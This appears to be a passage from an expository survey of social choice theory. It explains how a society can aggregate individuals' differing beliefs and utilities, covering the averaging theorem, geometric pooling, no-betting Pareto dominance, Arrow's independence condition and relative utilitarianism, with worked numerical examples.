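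Even then, the town's planners need not claim to know more about interest rates than Ann and Bob. With equal weights, the community centre has a higher total utility than the conditional plan under either resident's beliefs. Ann prefers the plan for herself, but by her own forecast it is worth only 0.2 to Bob. If Ann and Bob each cared equally about both of them, both would choose the centre. The planners therefore overrule what the residents want for themselves without rejecting either resident's beliefs. They do need a way to compare the residents' utilities, and a defender of the Pareto principle may not accept such comparisons.

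*How perspective-based aggregation undermines the Pareto principle* (Sher, 2020) takes Mongin's argument further. Sher thinks society should consider people's broader perspectives as well as the reasons for each preference. People often form a preference by combining several criteria. Sher argues that if society takes those criteria into account directly, it will naturally violate the Pareto principle.

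Suppose three residents would each support a dam that prevented floods, generated useful power or improved irrigation. The first believes it would only prevent floods, the second that it would only generate power, and the third that it would only improve irrigation, so all three want the dam. But if the town takes a majority vote on whether the dam would provide each benefit, it rejects all three claims by two votes to one and has no reason left to build.

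A defender of the Pareto principle could blame the voting procedure, since a majority vote ignores how confident people are. If each resident were certain of one benefit and ruled out the other two, averaging their probabilities would give each benefit a one-third chance. The dam might then be worth building, depending on its cost and the value of each benefit. People's reasons can overturn a unanimous preference or support it, depending on how society combines them.

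## Weaker unanimity conditions and the averaging of beliefs

If the trouble with the ex ante Pareto principle is spurious unanimity, society could apply the principle only where people's beliefs agree. Gilboa and colleagues developed this idea in 2004, in the paper that introduced the duel example.

They limit the principle to *agreed lotteries*, which are acts whose outcomes have the same probabilities in everyone's opinion. "Library if the die shows 1 to 8" is an agreed lottery for Ann and Bob, because both think the die is fair. "Library if interest rates fall" is not, because Ann puts the probability of a fall at 0.8 and Bob puts it at 0.3. The *restricted Pareto condition* requires society to be indifferent between two agreed lotteries whenever all its members are.

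Under the restricted condition, the town no longer has to copy one resident. A compromise probability of 0.55 violated Pareto indifference in two comparisons, but each involved an act that depended on interest rates. The restricted condition does not apply to either comparison, so the town can use 0.55. The condition also does not require the town to adopt the plan to open the library if rates fall and the pool if they do not.

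### The averaging theorem

Suppose that society and all its members maximise subjective expected utility, and that their probabilities are countably additive and divisible without limit. Gilboa and colleagues proved that society satisfies the restricted Pareto condition if and only if there are weights vᵢ and cᵢ and a constant b such that

p₀(E) = Σ vᵢpᵢ(E) for every event E, with Σ vᵢ = 1, and

u₀(x) = Σ cᵢuᵢ(x) + b for every outcome x.

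The second equation is Harsanyi's. The first is more surprising, because the condition applies only to acts whose probabilities people agree on, yet it determines how society must treat events they disagree about.

The proof starts with an event E that every individual thinks is 50% likely. Suppose society prefers outcome x to outcome y. One act yields x if E occurs and y otherwise, and another does the reverse. Both acts are agreed lotteries, and everyone is indifferent between them, so society must be too. Society therefore also thinks E is 50% likely.

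The next step uses Lyapunov's convexity theorem. Each event has a list of three probabilities, those given by Ann, Bob and society. The theorem implies that for any point on the line segment between two such lists, some event has exactly those probabilities. Now suppose that Ann and Bob each consider events E and F equally probable, but society does not.

| Event | Ann | Bob | Society |
|---|---|---|---|
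| E | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| F | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Not F | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| An event halfway between E and "not F" | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.45 |

By Lyapunov's theorem, an event with the probabilities in the last row must exist. Ann and Bob both think this event is 50% likely but society does not, which contradicts the first step. So society's probability for an event can depend only on Ann's and Bob's probabilities for it.

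This dependence must also be linear. Suppose Ann's and Bob's probabilities for an event each lie the same fraction of the way between their probabilities for two other events. By Lyapunov's theorem, there is an event with the same individual probabilities for which society's probability also lies that fraction of the way between its probabilities for the other two. Society's probability is therefore a weighted sum of Ann's and Bob's, with no constant term because everyone gives the impossible event probability zero. The weights sum to one because everyone gives the certain event probability one.

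The remaining step is to show that society's utility is a weighted sum of individual utilities. For any list of probabilities that sum to one, Lyapunov's theorem guarantees a division of the states into events that have those probabilities for everyone, including society. Every von Neumann–Morgenstern lottery therefore corresponds to an agreed lottery, so Harsanyi's theorem applies and gives the result.

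Conversely, if society averages its members' beliefs with weights that sum to one, it adopts any probability they all agree on. Its expected utility for a lottery with agreed probabilities is then a weighted sum of theirs, plus a constant, so it is indifferent between two such lotteries whenever they all are.

The theorem puts few limits on the weights. The weights on beliefs need not match the weights on utilities, and any of them can be zero, so a society that copies Ann in everything satisfies the condition. As in Harsanyi's theorem, weights can also be negative. A society could give Ann's belief a weight of 2 and Bob's a weight of −1, provided the result is a probability measure. To rule out negative weights on utilities, one can require society to weakly prefer one agreed lottery to another whenever everyone does. A similar requirement for judgements of likelihood rules out negative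 weights on beliefs. Neither requirement determines how large the positive weights should be.

Some models in which society considers several probability measures also use averages. In *Utilitarian Preferences With Multiple Priors* (2016), for example, each of society's measures is a weighted average of individuals' measures.

### Learning after averaging

Linear pooling gives different answers depending on whether a group averages its opinions before or after it learns something. Suppose two people have the following beliefs, and the group gives them equal weight.

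| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Second person | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Average | 0.45 | 0.1 | 0.45 |

Everyone then learns that state 3 is false. Under Bayes's rule, a person who learns this divides the probabilities of the remaining states by their total. If the group applies the rule to its average, state 1 gets a probability of 0.45/0.55, or about 0.818. If the two people update first, they give state 1 probabilities of 0.8/0.9 and 0.1/0.2, which average about 0.694.

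The results differ because updating the average changes the weights. The first person had given "not state 3" a probability of 0.9 and the second had given it 0.2, so Bayes's rule weights their updated opinions in the ratio 9 to 2. Updating each person's beliefs first and then averaging them gives the two opinions equal weight.

This can lead the group to abandon its plans. Suppose a project is worth 1 in state 1 and nothing in state 2, and a safe alternative is worth 0.75 in both. Before the news, the group plans to choose the project if it learns that state 3 is false, because the project's expected value would then be 0.818, which is more than 0.75. If the group averages beliefs again after the news, it chooses the safe alternative, even though it made the plan for exactly this news.

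The group could average beliefs once and then keep updating the result, but it would have to keep using weights based on opinions that people no longer hold. Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, notes that linear pooling conflicts with Bayes's rule even when the weights depend on people's current opinions, unless one person has all the weight.

Dietrich asks which groups can be rational over time as well as at each moment. He considers rules that turn every list of individual SEU preferences into an SEU preference for the group, and imposes three requirements:

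- *Dynamic rationality.* When everyone learns that an event has occurred, the group's new preferences are its old preferences conditional on that event.
- *Minimal Pareto.* If everyone has the same beliefs about all events and is indifferent between two acts, the group is indifferent too.
- *Continuity.* If individual preferences converge to a certain list, the group's preferences converge to those the rule assigns to that list.

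He assumes that there are at least three states, that their number is finite, and that everyone regards at least one of the same states as possible. While people's utilities stay fixed, the rules that satisfy the three requirements are exactly those that combine utilities linearly and beliefs geometrically. The group's probability for a state s is proportional to

p₁(s)^v₁ × p₂(s)^v₂ × … × pₙ(s)^vₙ,

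where the weights are not negative and sum to one. If people's utilities can change as well, the weights may depend on the utilities but not on the beliefs.

In the example, geometric pooling with equal weights gives the three states probabilities of about 0.425, 0.150 and 0.425. After the news rules out state 3, state 1 has a probability of about 0.739, whether the group pools or updates first. The order doesn't matter because geometric pooling combines each person's ratio between the probabilities of two states. The first person thinks state 1 is eight times as likely as state 2, and the second thinks they are equally likely, so the group's ratio is the geometric mean, √8. Ruling out state 3 leaves these ratios unchanged.

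But the two people agree that state 2 has a probability of 0.1, while the group gives it 0.150. Both people are indifferent between a bet on state 2 and a lottery with an agreed 10% chance of the same prize. The group prefers the bet if it wants the prize, which violates the restricted Pareto condition. Dietrich conjectures that a rule can satisfy both that condition and dynamic rationality only if it gives all the weight to one person's beliefs.

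Dietrich gives up the restricted condition because people can agree on a probability for conflicting reasons. Suppose everyone is nearly certain that Brexit will harm the British economy. Some think so because they trust government advisers, who they believe predicted harm. Others believe the advisers predicted no harm and are wrong. Dietrich calls a preference based on this kind of agreement *indirectly spurious*. Minimal Pareto avoids the problem because it applies only when people agree about everything, including what the advisers said and whether they are reliable, so it rarely applies to a real group.

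Geometric pooling also depends on how finely one describes the states. If we combine states 2 and 3, the two people still give state 1 probabilities of 0.8 and 0.1, but the group's probability for it falls from 0.425 to 0.4. The linear average is 0.45 either way. Dietrich replies that an ideally rational group would use one fixed and fully detailed set of states. He adds that real people often change their probabilities when someone redescribes the possibilities, so linear pooling is not stable in practice either.

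### Agreement that hides information

Averaging has another fault when people have different information. Suppose two people initially think three states are equally likely. One then gets evidence that rules out state 3, and the other gets evidence that rules out state 1.

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Second person | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Linear pooling, equal weights | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
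| Geometric pooling, equal weights | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Both people give state 2 a probability of one-half, so the restricted Pareto condition requires society to do the same, whatever weights it uses. Yet their combined evidence proves that state 2 is the true state. If society must choose between a prize it receives in state 2 and a 60% chance of the same prize, where both people agree on the 60%, it will choose the 60% chance and give up a certain win.

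Pivato and Tchouante call this problem *complementary ignorance*, a term from earlier work by Mongin and Pivato. They point out that society could easily avoid the mistake. It must already know people's probabilities to apply the restricted condition, and a probability of zero shows that a person has ruled an event out.

Geometric pooling gives the right answer if both people have positive weight, because it excludes any state to which either person assigns probability zero. This is an advantage only if the zeros come from evidence. If the second person had ruled out state 1 from stubbornness alone, geometric pooling would make the group rule it out too, while linear pooling would still give it a probability of one quarter.

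Mongin had already criticised unanimity about probabilities in 1997. In his urn example, two people who had each drawn a white ball each put the probability that the number of white balls was even at only 10%, although their answers together proved that it was even. Any weighted average of their probabilities is also 10%. Mongin concludes that society need not consider one event more likely than another just because every individual does.

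In this case, whether geometric pooling succeeds depends on how the states are described. With four states, one for each combination of colours, each person rules out the two in which their own ball is black. Only the state with two white balls remains, so the group is certain that the number is even. With two states, "even" and "odd", both people have the same probabilities, so the group gives "even" a probability of 10%.

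One exchange of answers is enough to correct the mistake in this example, but Mongin conjectures that for any fixed number of exchanges, there is an example in which people still agree on a misleading probability at the end.

He also considered a cautious remedy, under which society would respect a unanimous preference only if people agreed on which events are more likely and which outcomes are better. This excludes all the earlier examples of spurious unanimity, but it still requires an SEU society to respect unanimous judgments about probabilities. Suppose everyone ranks two outcomes in the same order. We can give the better one a utility of 1 and the worse one a utility of 0, so that the expected utility of a bet on an event is its probability. If everyone thinks A is more likely than not, they all prefer a bet on A to a bet against it. They also agree on which event is more likely and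 which outcome is better, so society must share their preference and therefore must also think A is more likely than not.

Mongin adds that, in Savage's framework, society respects unanimous comparisons of likelihood if and only if it pools its members' beliefs linearly. To avoid the faults of averaging, society must therefore sometimes reject beliefs that all its members share.

### Values without a rule for beliefs

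Pivato and Tchouante think that one theorem should not determine both society's values and its beliefs, because how much each person's interests should count is an ethical question, while the probability of an event such as a flood is a question about evidence. They therefore look for a unanimity condition that implies Harsanyi's weighted sum of utilities without determining society's probabilities.

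A small change to the restricted Pareto condition blocks the averaging proof. The changed condition applies only to events on whose probability society itself agrees with its members, so it cannot force society to accept the one-half probability that everyone else accepts, as the proof requires. But it still applies in cases of complementary ignorance. Suppose two residents and a planner have each narrowed the truth down to state C and one other state, which is different for each of them. If each gives C a probability of one-quarter, all three agree on a 75% chance that C is false, even though their combined evidence proves that C is true.

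Their main proposal relies on *almost-objective uncertainty*, which the mathematician Henri Poincaré used to explain why people with different beliefs assign similar probabilities to roulette results. Suppose Ann and Bob disagree about how full a reservoir will be next June, as a fraction between 0 and 1. Ann's probability density rises linearly from zero at empty, and Bob's falls linearly to zero at full. They assign the following probabilities to a particular decimal digit of the fraction being even.

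| Decimal digit | Ann | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| First | 45% | 55% |
| Second | 49.5% | 50.5% |
| Third | 49.95% | 50.05% |

The further along the digit is, the closer they both come to assigning probability one-half to its being even. An act that yields the library if the digit is even and the pool if it is odd therefore becomes closer to a coin toss for both of them. Sets of digits other than the even ones give other probabilities.

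The *almost-objective Pareto* condition applies to sequences of such acts. If everyone settles on a strict preference for one sequence over another as the acts depend on later and later digits, society must not settle on the opposite preference. Assuming that everyone strictly prefers some lottery to another, Pivato and Tchouante show that this condition holds exactly when society's utility is a weighted sum of individual utilities, with no negative weights. In the limit, the value of each act depends only on utilities and on probabilities that everyone accepts, so disagreements about the reservoir no longer affect it and an argument like Harsanyi's applies.

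New information does not change the result. Learning that the reservoir will be more than half full changes Ann's and Bob's probabilities for the first digit, but hardly affects their probabilities for the tenth. Even someone who learned the tenth digit would know no more about digits far beyond it. Differences in private information therefore cannot create a misleading agreement in the limit.

A society that follows this condition can take its probabilities from a hydrologist, a geometric average or any other source that leaves them suitably smooth, but its utility function must be related to its members' utilities. Because the condition leaves the choice of probabilities so open, it gives no direct guidance on whether to build a sea wall, and it allows society to reject a forecast that every resident accepts for good reasons.

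Pivato and Tchouante offer a condition for societies that do want a rule for combining beliefs. It applies to acts with two possible outcomes that all members and society rank in the same order. If all members prefer one such act to another with the same two outcomes, society must prefer it too. For SEU preferences, the condition is equivalent to linear pooling with nonnegative weights, so it reintroduces the faults of averaging.

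### Testing an agreement with other beliefs

Another approach is to check whether people's agreement would survive a change in their beliefs. Billot and Qu (2021), in *Utilitarian Aggregation with Heterogeneous Beliefs*, propose a *belief-proof Pareto condition*, which restricts unanimity to beliefs that society can consider reasonable. They show that it is equivalent to averaging beliefs and utilities separately, with no negative weights. It excludes the negative weights that the restricted Pareto condition allows, but it cannot avoid the problems with updating and private information, because society's beliefs are still a linear average of individual beliefs.

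In *Deliberative Democracy and Utilitarianism* (2022), Billot and Qu derive the same kind of average from a condition in which each person compares two acts twice, once using their own beliefs and society's utilities, and once using society's beliefs and their own utilities. If everyone weakly prefers the same act in either comparison, society must too.

Ann and Bob's choice between the conditional plan and the community centre shows how this differs from the ordinary Pareto principle. Suppose society assigns a utility of 0.5 to each of the library and the pool, a utility of 0.6 to the centre, and a probability of 0.55 to a fall in interest rates. With society's utilities, the plan is worth 0.5 to both residents whatever they believe, so both would choose the centre. With society's beliefs, the plan is worth 0.55 to Ann and 0.45 to Bob, and both would again choose the centre. Society must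 therefore choose the centre, although Ann and Bob both actually prefer the plan.

Gilboa and colleagues take a more permissive approach in their 2014 paper, which compared the fruit swap with the oil bet. They ask whether there is any single belief that would justify a choice for everyone. A person is *involved* in a choice between f and g if there is at least one state in which they are not indifferent between the two outcomes. Act f *no-betting Pareto dominates* act g if somebody is involved and two further conditions hold:

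1. Everyone involved prefers f to g, given their own beliefs.
2. There is a probability measure q such that everyone involved would still prefer f to g if they all believed q.

The probability q need not be anyone's actual belief. Building the sea wall, which Anna and David both want, passes the test because both would prefer it at any chance of a surge above 60%. The start-up investment passes in the same way. Ann and Bob's plan fails, because Ann would prefer it to the centre only if the chance of a fall in rates were above 60%, and Bob only if it were below 40%. The duel and the oil bet fail for the same reason.

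The second condition can be checked without searching for q, because such a belief exists if and only if, for every way of weighting the people, the weighted sum of their utilities is higher under f than under g in at least one state. The proof imagines a game in which one player chooses a state, the other chooses a person, and the first wins what that person gains in that state from having f instead of g. A shared belief under which everyone expects to gain from f is a random strategy that guarantees the first player a positive average gain. By the minimax theorem, this strategy exists exactly when every weighting of the people leaves a positive weighted gain in at least one state. Ann and Bob's plan fails this test at equal weights, since it gives a total utility of 1 in both states and the centre gives 1.2.

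The test always rejects pure bets over money. Suppose everyone starts with a fixed amount, nobody likes risk for its own sake, and the bet only moves money between people. Under a shared belief, each person would accept the bet only if it raised their expected wealth. But expected wealth cannot rise for everyone when the total stays the same. Insurance can pass the test, because a person who already faces a risk may accept lower expected wealth to reduce it.

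More generally, Gilboa and colleagues show that a trade over money that fails the test reveals a disagreement that others could exploit. A bookmaker who saw the trade and knew the traders' utilities, but not their exact beliefs, could design a bet that at least some of them would accept even if they were fully insured.

No-betting Pareto dominance does not rank every pair of acts, so it cannot replace a social preference when a country must decide whether to build nuclear power plants. It suits a regulator who wants to know whether a proposed trade is more than a bet. The regulator needs to know the traders' utilities and that they want to trade, but does not need to know their probabilities. Gilboa and colleagues imagine requiring pension funds to produce a single belief under which all parties to a large trade would gain.

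The freedom to choose any shared belief is also a weakness. Suppose Abigail and Bart each have $2 and can invest it in a joint project. In state 1 the project pays Abigail $3 and Bart nothing, in state 2 it does the reverse, and in state 3 it pays them $4 each. Abigail is certain of state 1 and Bart is certain of state 2. If both thought the three states equally likely, each would expect about $2.33, so the investment passes the test. But it passes only because of state 3, which both investors think is impossible. Someone could justify almost any agreement, including the duel, by adding to the model a state in which everyone does well enough.

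Markus Brunnermeier, Alp Simsek and Wei Xiong avoid this by considering only people's own beliefs and mixtures of them. No mixture of Abigail's and Bart's beliefs gives state 3 a positive probability, so none would make the project attractive to both. Qu's *Belief-Consistent-Pareto Dominance* (2017) proposes a looser restriction. The shared belief may be new, but it must assign the same probability as the people do wherever they already agree. In Qu's example, Alice and Bob bet on the filling of a $90 pillow. The following table includes what each pays for the pillow and, if the filling is goose down, half the resale price.

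| Filling | Alice's probability | Bob's probability | Alice's gain | Bob's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goose down | 10% | 10% | $30 | $30 |
| Feather | 10% | 80% | −$100 | $10 |
| Polyester | 80% | 10% | $10 | −$100 |

Alice and Bob each expect to gain $1. The bet passes the no-betting test because both would also expect to gain if they agreed that goose down had a 70% chance, feather 20% and polyester 10%. It fails Qu's test because both actually give goose down a 10% chance. At that chance their combined expected gain is −$75, so at least one of them would expect to lose whatever chances they agreed on for the other two fillings.

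Qu argues that the usual reason for overruling people, that their beliefs conflict, is no reason to reject the beliefs they share. Gilboa and colleagues answer that when people disagree, at least one of them must be wrong, and all of them may be. The agreement between the two people who each gave state 2 a probability of one-half was misleading.

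## Arrow's conditions and the choice of weights

Harsanyi's theorem and the restricted Pareto theorem both imply that society's utility is a weighted sum of individual utilities, but neither determines the weights. Suppose the town's only options are to open the library, the pool or neither, and it assigns them utilities of 7, 2 and 0. These are weighted sums of Ann's and Bob's utilities, with weights of 7 for Ann and 2 for Bob. Any other three numbers would also be weighted sums plus a constant, so Harsanyi's formula does not rule out any assignment of utilities here. *Belief-Averaging and Relative Utilitarianism* notes that this is usually the case when there are at least as many people as outcomes.

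Both theorems also apply to one list of preferences at a time, so the weights may change whenever anyone's preferences do. Sprumont complains that such results do not explain how to scale people's utilities, or how the scales should change with preferences.

One remedy is to use a social welfare function, which assigns a social ranking to every possible list of individual preferences, and to impose conditions that connect its rankings for different lists. Sprumont compares such a function to a constitution, which society adopts before anyone reports their preferences.

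### Arrow's independence condition

The best-known condition of this kind is Arrow's *independence of irrelevant alternatives*. Applied to acts, it requires society's ranking of two acts to depend only on how each person ranks those two. If nobody changes their mind about how f and g compare, society's ranking of them can't change, even if people change their minds about other acts.

This prevents society from considering how strongly people prefer one act to another. *Belief-Averaging and Relative Utilitarianism* illustrates the problem in an example with two people and three acts.

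| Act | First person's SEU | Second person's SEU |
|---|---|---|
| f | 1 | 0 |
| g | 0 | 1 |
| h | α | α |

For every α between 0 and 1, the first person ranks the acts f, h, g and the second ranks them g, h, f. Arrow's condition therefore requires the same social ranking when α is 0.01 as when it is 0.99. But h gives both people almost nothing when α is 0.01 and almost everything they want when α is 0.99, so it seems reasonable for society to rank h last in the first case and first in the second.

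Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, repeat a more dramatic example by the economist David Pearce. Four of five kindergarten children prefer x to y, because x gives each of them 1,001 toys and y only 1,000. The fifth child has a fatal illness that y would cure and x would not. Society can see that the four have little at stake only if it knows how they compare losing a toy with something else, such as their own death. Arrow's condition rules out using this comparison if x and y are the only options under consideration.

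Arrow proved that when there are at least three options and people may rank them in any order, only a dictatorship satisfies both independence of irrelevant alternatives and the Pareto principle. Expected utility theory limits the preferences people can have, but *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences* (2017) reports several versions of Arrow's theorem for people who rank lotteries by expected utility. The problem therefore remains even when everyone agrees on the probabilities.

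### Adding rescaled utilities

In *Relative Utilitarianism*, Dhillon and Mertens (1999) weakened Arrow's conditions for lotteries, chiefly by allowing society to respond to the intensity of people's preferences. They found that only one rule, relative utilitarianism, satisfies the weaker conditions. It rescales each person's utility so that their worst outcome is worth 0 and their best is worth 1, then adds the results. If the utilities in the last table are on this scale, f and g each score 1 and h scores 2α. Society therefore ranks the compromise, h, last when α is below one-half and first when α is above it.

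Florian Brandl extended this result to people with different beliefs in *Belief-Averaging and Relative Utilitarianism*. He assumes that society and all its members have SEU preferences, and imposes six conditions on the social welfare function. Four of them are fairly mild:

- *Faithfulness.* If everyone is indifferent between all acts, so is society.
- *No belief imposition.* Nobody can make society adopt their belief. Society may share a person's belief only if it would have had the same belief without that person.
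- *Continuity.* Small changes in individual preferences lead only to small changes in society's preferences.
- *Anonymity.* If people exchange preferences with each other, society's preferences stay the same.

The fifth condition, *restricted monotonicity*, concerns a person who is at first indifferent between all acts and then acquires preferences. If society was indifferent between f and g before this change and the person now prefers f, society must prefer f too, provided that the person's new belief gives each outcome of f the same probability as society's old belief did, and likewise for g. The person can therefore break a tie, but only if they and society agree on the probabilities of each act's outcomes.

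The sixth, *independence of redundant acts*, replaces Arrow's condition. Suppose the town could also hire a bus that carries books and a paddling pool, and Ann and Bob both value the bus at 0.5. The bus is redundant, because both consider it exactly as good as tossing a coin to choose between the library and the pool. Now suppose its value falls to 0.3 for Ann and rises to 0.6 for Bob. It is still redundant, because both consider it exactly as good as a lottery with a 30% chance of the library, a 60% chance of the pool and a 10% chance of nothing. Brandl's condition requires society to rank the acts that involve only the library, the pool and nothing as it did before the change.

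More generally, the condition applies to a set of acts that each person ranks the same way in two lists of preferences. In both lists, each act outside the set must have a counterpart inside it that everyone considers equally good. The condition lets society respond when α rises from 0.01 to 0.99, because no lottery over f and g is worth 0.99 to both people.

Brandl proved that if there are at least three people and four outcomes, only one rule satisfies these six conditions. The rule averages people's beliefs, rescales each person's utility to run from 0 to 1, and adds the utilities, leaving out anyone who is indifferent between all acts. The theorem does not cover lists in which everyone's tastes are either identical or exactly opposed.

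The proof begins by showing that faithfulness and restricted monotonicity imply the restricted Pareto condition, so society's belief and utility must be weighted sums of its members' beliefs and utilities. When a newcomer acquires preferences, society's new belief is a mixture of the newcomer's belief and society's old one. The other people's weights therefore stay in the same proportions, so each person's weight can depend only on their own preferences. The same is true of the weights on utilities.

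Next, Brandl rules out negative weights on beliefs. If a person's weight were always negative, society would give some event a negative probability for some list of preferences. If the weight changed sign, continuity would require it to pass through zero, and in a society of two, the other person would then impose their belief. Independence of redundant acts makes each person's weights the same whatever their preferences, and anonymity makes them equal for everyone.

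### When the rule overrides a preference

An example from Brandl shows how this rule differs from the Pareto principle. Act f yields outcome a in state 1 and outcome b in state 2, while act g yields c in both. The example has only two people and three outcomes, so it is too small for the theorem, but we can still apply the rule.

| | Probability of state 1 | Probability of state 2 | Utility of a | Utility of b | Utility of c | Value of f | Value of g |
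|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 90% | 10% | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Second person | 10% | 90% | 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Society | 50% | 50% | 1 | 1 | 1.7 | **1** | **1.7** |

The second person prefers f and the first is indifferent, so the strict Pareto principle requires society to prefer f, but Brandl's rule ranks g well above f. Each person likes f because they expect it to yield their favourite outcome, and one of them must be wrong. Both would prefer g if they agreed on any probability for state 1 between 20% and 90%.

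The example also shows why monotonicity is restricted. If the second person were at first indifferent between all acts, society would have the first person's preferences and be indifferent between f and g. If the second person then came to prefer f to g, unrestricted monotonicity would require society to do the same. The restricted condition does not apply, because society's old belief gave f a 90% chance of yielding a, and the second person's belief gives it only 10%.

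As Brandl acknowledges, his rule can mislead people who have different private information, because it averages beliefs. Two of his conditions also refer directly to beliefs, so they make sense only if the probabilities in Savage's theorem are what people really believe. People's choices among acts cannot establish this.

### Does everyone have the same amount at stake?

Rescaling each person's utilities to run from 0 to 1 makes the gap between best and worst the same size for everyone. Suppose a kindergarten has five children and only two possible outcomes. In x, four children each get an extra toy and the fifth dies. In y, the fifth child lives and the others go without the extra toy. If the four prefer x and the fifth prefers y, x scores 4 and y scores 1, so society chooses x.

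Peitler and Schlag get a better answer by adding to the list outcomes in which one of the other four children dies and the rest get 1,001 toys. If having one toy fewer now lowers a child's utility by 0.001, x still scores 4, but y scores almost 5.

Peitler and Schlag show that the right list of options for rescaling utilities depends on which of Arrow's assumptions society keeps. Arrow implicitly assumed that society's ranking of two options does not depend on which others are available. If society weakens this assumption and keeps his independence condition, it must, given some other requirements, rescale utilities over the available options. If it keeps this assumption and weakens independence, it must rescale them over all possible options.

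Even the longest list cannot show that people have equal stakes. Someone who would be only slightly happier with their best possible outcome than with their worst has as much influence as someone whose best outcome would bring joy and whose worst would bring misery.

The method of comparison can also change practical decisions. Peitler and Schlag consider a monopolist that can charge students and adults different prices for a product that costs nothing to make. *Consumer surplus* is the product's monetary value to its buyers minus what they pay. The rescaled measure is 0 when nobody in the group buys the product and 1 when it is free.

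| Policy | Students' surplus | Adults' surplus | Students, rescaled | Adults, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students pay $20, adults $35 | $10,000 | $61,250 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Everyone pays $30 | $2,500 | $80,000 | 0.06 | 0.33 |

The single price produces a total surplus of $82,500, compared with $71,250 for separate prices. But with equal numbers of students and adults, the average rescaled utility is 0.25 with separate prices and only about 0.19 with the single price. The single price does better on the rescaled measure only if students make up less than about 29% of the buyers. Adding up dollars is not neutral either, since it assumes a dollar matters equally to everyone.

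Rescaling also makes society's ranking depend on outcomes it is not comparing. In an example of Sprumont's, one patient has disease A and another has disease B. Each cares only about the treatment for their own disease, and values no treatment at 0, a good one at 0.5 and an excellent one at 1. Society is therefore indifferent between developing a good treatment for A alone and a good treatment for B alone. If researchers then discover that an excellent treatment for B is impossible, a good one becomes the second patient's best outcome, and rescaling raises its utility to 1. Society now prefers to treat B, although neither patient's preferences have changed.

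According to *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024), Arrow noticed in 1951 that rescaling is sensitive to dominated options, which are worse for everyone than some other option. Whoever lists the options can therefore influence the decision. Peitler and Schlag warn that if nothing determines which outcomes are relevant, a planner could justify almost any decision by choosing the outcomes carefully.

Dhillon and Mertens, whom Brandl quotes, answered that the list should include each person's best and worst alternatives among all those possible, "limited only by feasibility and justice". This prevents a planner from choosing a new list for every decision, but society must first decide which outcomes are just.

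### The case for rescaling

Karni and Weymark (2024), in *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*, defend rescaling as an ethical principle, not as a measure of how happy people are. Following a suggestion by the economist Lionel Robbins, they treat everyone as having the same capacity for well-being, even if people's capacities differ.

Karni and Weymark measure the strength of a preference in chances of getting one's best outcome instead of one's worst. If Ann considers one lottery as good as a 70% chance of her best outcome, and another as good as a 50% chance, she prefers the first with a strength of 0.2. Suppose Bob prefers the second with the same strength, and everyone else is indifferent. Karni and Weymark's *impartiality* condition then requires society to be indifferent too.

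In Harsanyi's formula, Ann's weight times 0.2 must then equal Bob's weight times 0.2, so their weights are equal. The argument works for any two people, provided that for each person there are two lotteries between which only that person has a preference. It needs only one list of preferences, so the weights can be determined without conditions that connect different lists. But the impartiality condition already assumes that 0.2 on Ann's scale matters as much as 0.2 on Bob's. Someone who rejects that comparison has no reason to accept equal weights.

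There is also a practical argument for rescaling. *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities* (2019) points out that it prevents people from outweighing others by reporting enormous utilities, although they may still gain by misreporting in other ways.

It is also unclear what a neutral alternative would be. Caradonna and Raines (2026), in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, call people's utilities comparable if they have a common unit. To find one, they look for a change that society can make in larger or smaller amounts, such as adding more of some good, and that raises everyone's utility by the same number each time. They show that Harsanyi's sum, relative utilitarianism and the *Nash rule*, which multiplies utilities, all use comparable utilities and differ only in the unit. People's preferences often allow several units, and society then needs an ethical or economic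 reason to choose one.

### Sprumont's rules

Sprumont keeps the ex ante Pareto principle and allows society to violate some of Savage's postulates. One of his rules calculates each person's expected utility using that person's own belief, rescales it to run from 0 to 1, and adds the results. *Belief-Averaging and Relative Utilitarianism* lists the conditions behind this rule, which include the full Pareto principle and P2. Another condition is that adding to the possible outcomes does not change how society ranks the original acts if everyone's best and worst outcomes stay the same.

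This condition does not help with the two diseases, where the second patient's best outcome changes. Sprumont thinks people can often identify the worst relevant outcome but not the best. He therefore also proposes a version of the Nash rule, which sets each person's worst outcome at 0 and multiplies everyone's expected utilities together. Nobody needs to know the best outcome, because doubling one person's utilities doubles the score of every act and leaves the ranking unchanged.

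The three rules give the following scores in Brandl's example.

| Rule | Act f | Act g |
|---|---|---|
| Average the beliefs and add rescaled utilities | 1 | **1.7** |
| Add rescaled expected utilities | **1.8** | 1.7 |
| Multiply expected utilities | **0.81** | 0.72 |

Sprumont proved that a rule must multiply utilities in this way if it satisfies continuity, a weak Pareto principle that covers unanimous strict preference and unanimous indifference, and *independence of harmless expansions*. This last condition means that adding an outcome to the list does not change society's ranking of the original acts if everyone finds the new outcome at least as good as their original worst. People may have unequal weights, which appear as exponents in the product and can depend on everyone's beliefs but not on their utilities. Anonymity alone does not make the weights equal, since it would allow society,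 for example, to give more weight to people whose beliefs are popular.

Multiplication also has drawbacks. With positive weights, an act scores 0 if anyone is certain to get their worst outcome. So if the patient with disease B gets no treatment, society is indifferent between a good and an excellent treatment for the patient with disease A, even though the excellent one would help that patient more without harming the other.

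Adding an outcome to the list can also change the ranking if that outcome is worse for someone than all the others. If the library and the pool are the only outcomes, each scores 0 and a coin toss between them scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so the town tosses the coin. Suppose the list then gains a water park, which Ann hates and Bob loves, and on the new scales the library, the pool and the park are worth 1, 0.9 and 0 to Ann, and 0, 0.1 and 1 to Bob. The pool scores 0.09 and the coin toss only about 0.05, so the town now prefers the pool. Sprumont's theorem implies that a rule that also had to ignore such additions would have to follow a single person for each list of beliefs, much as in Arrow's theorem.

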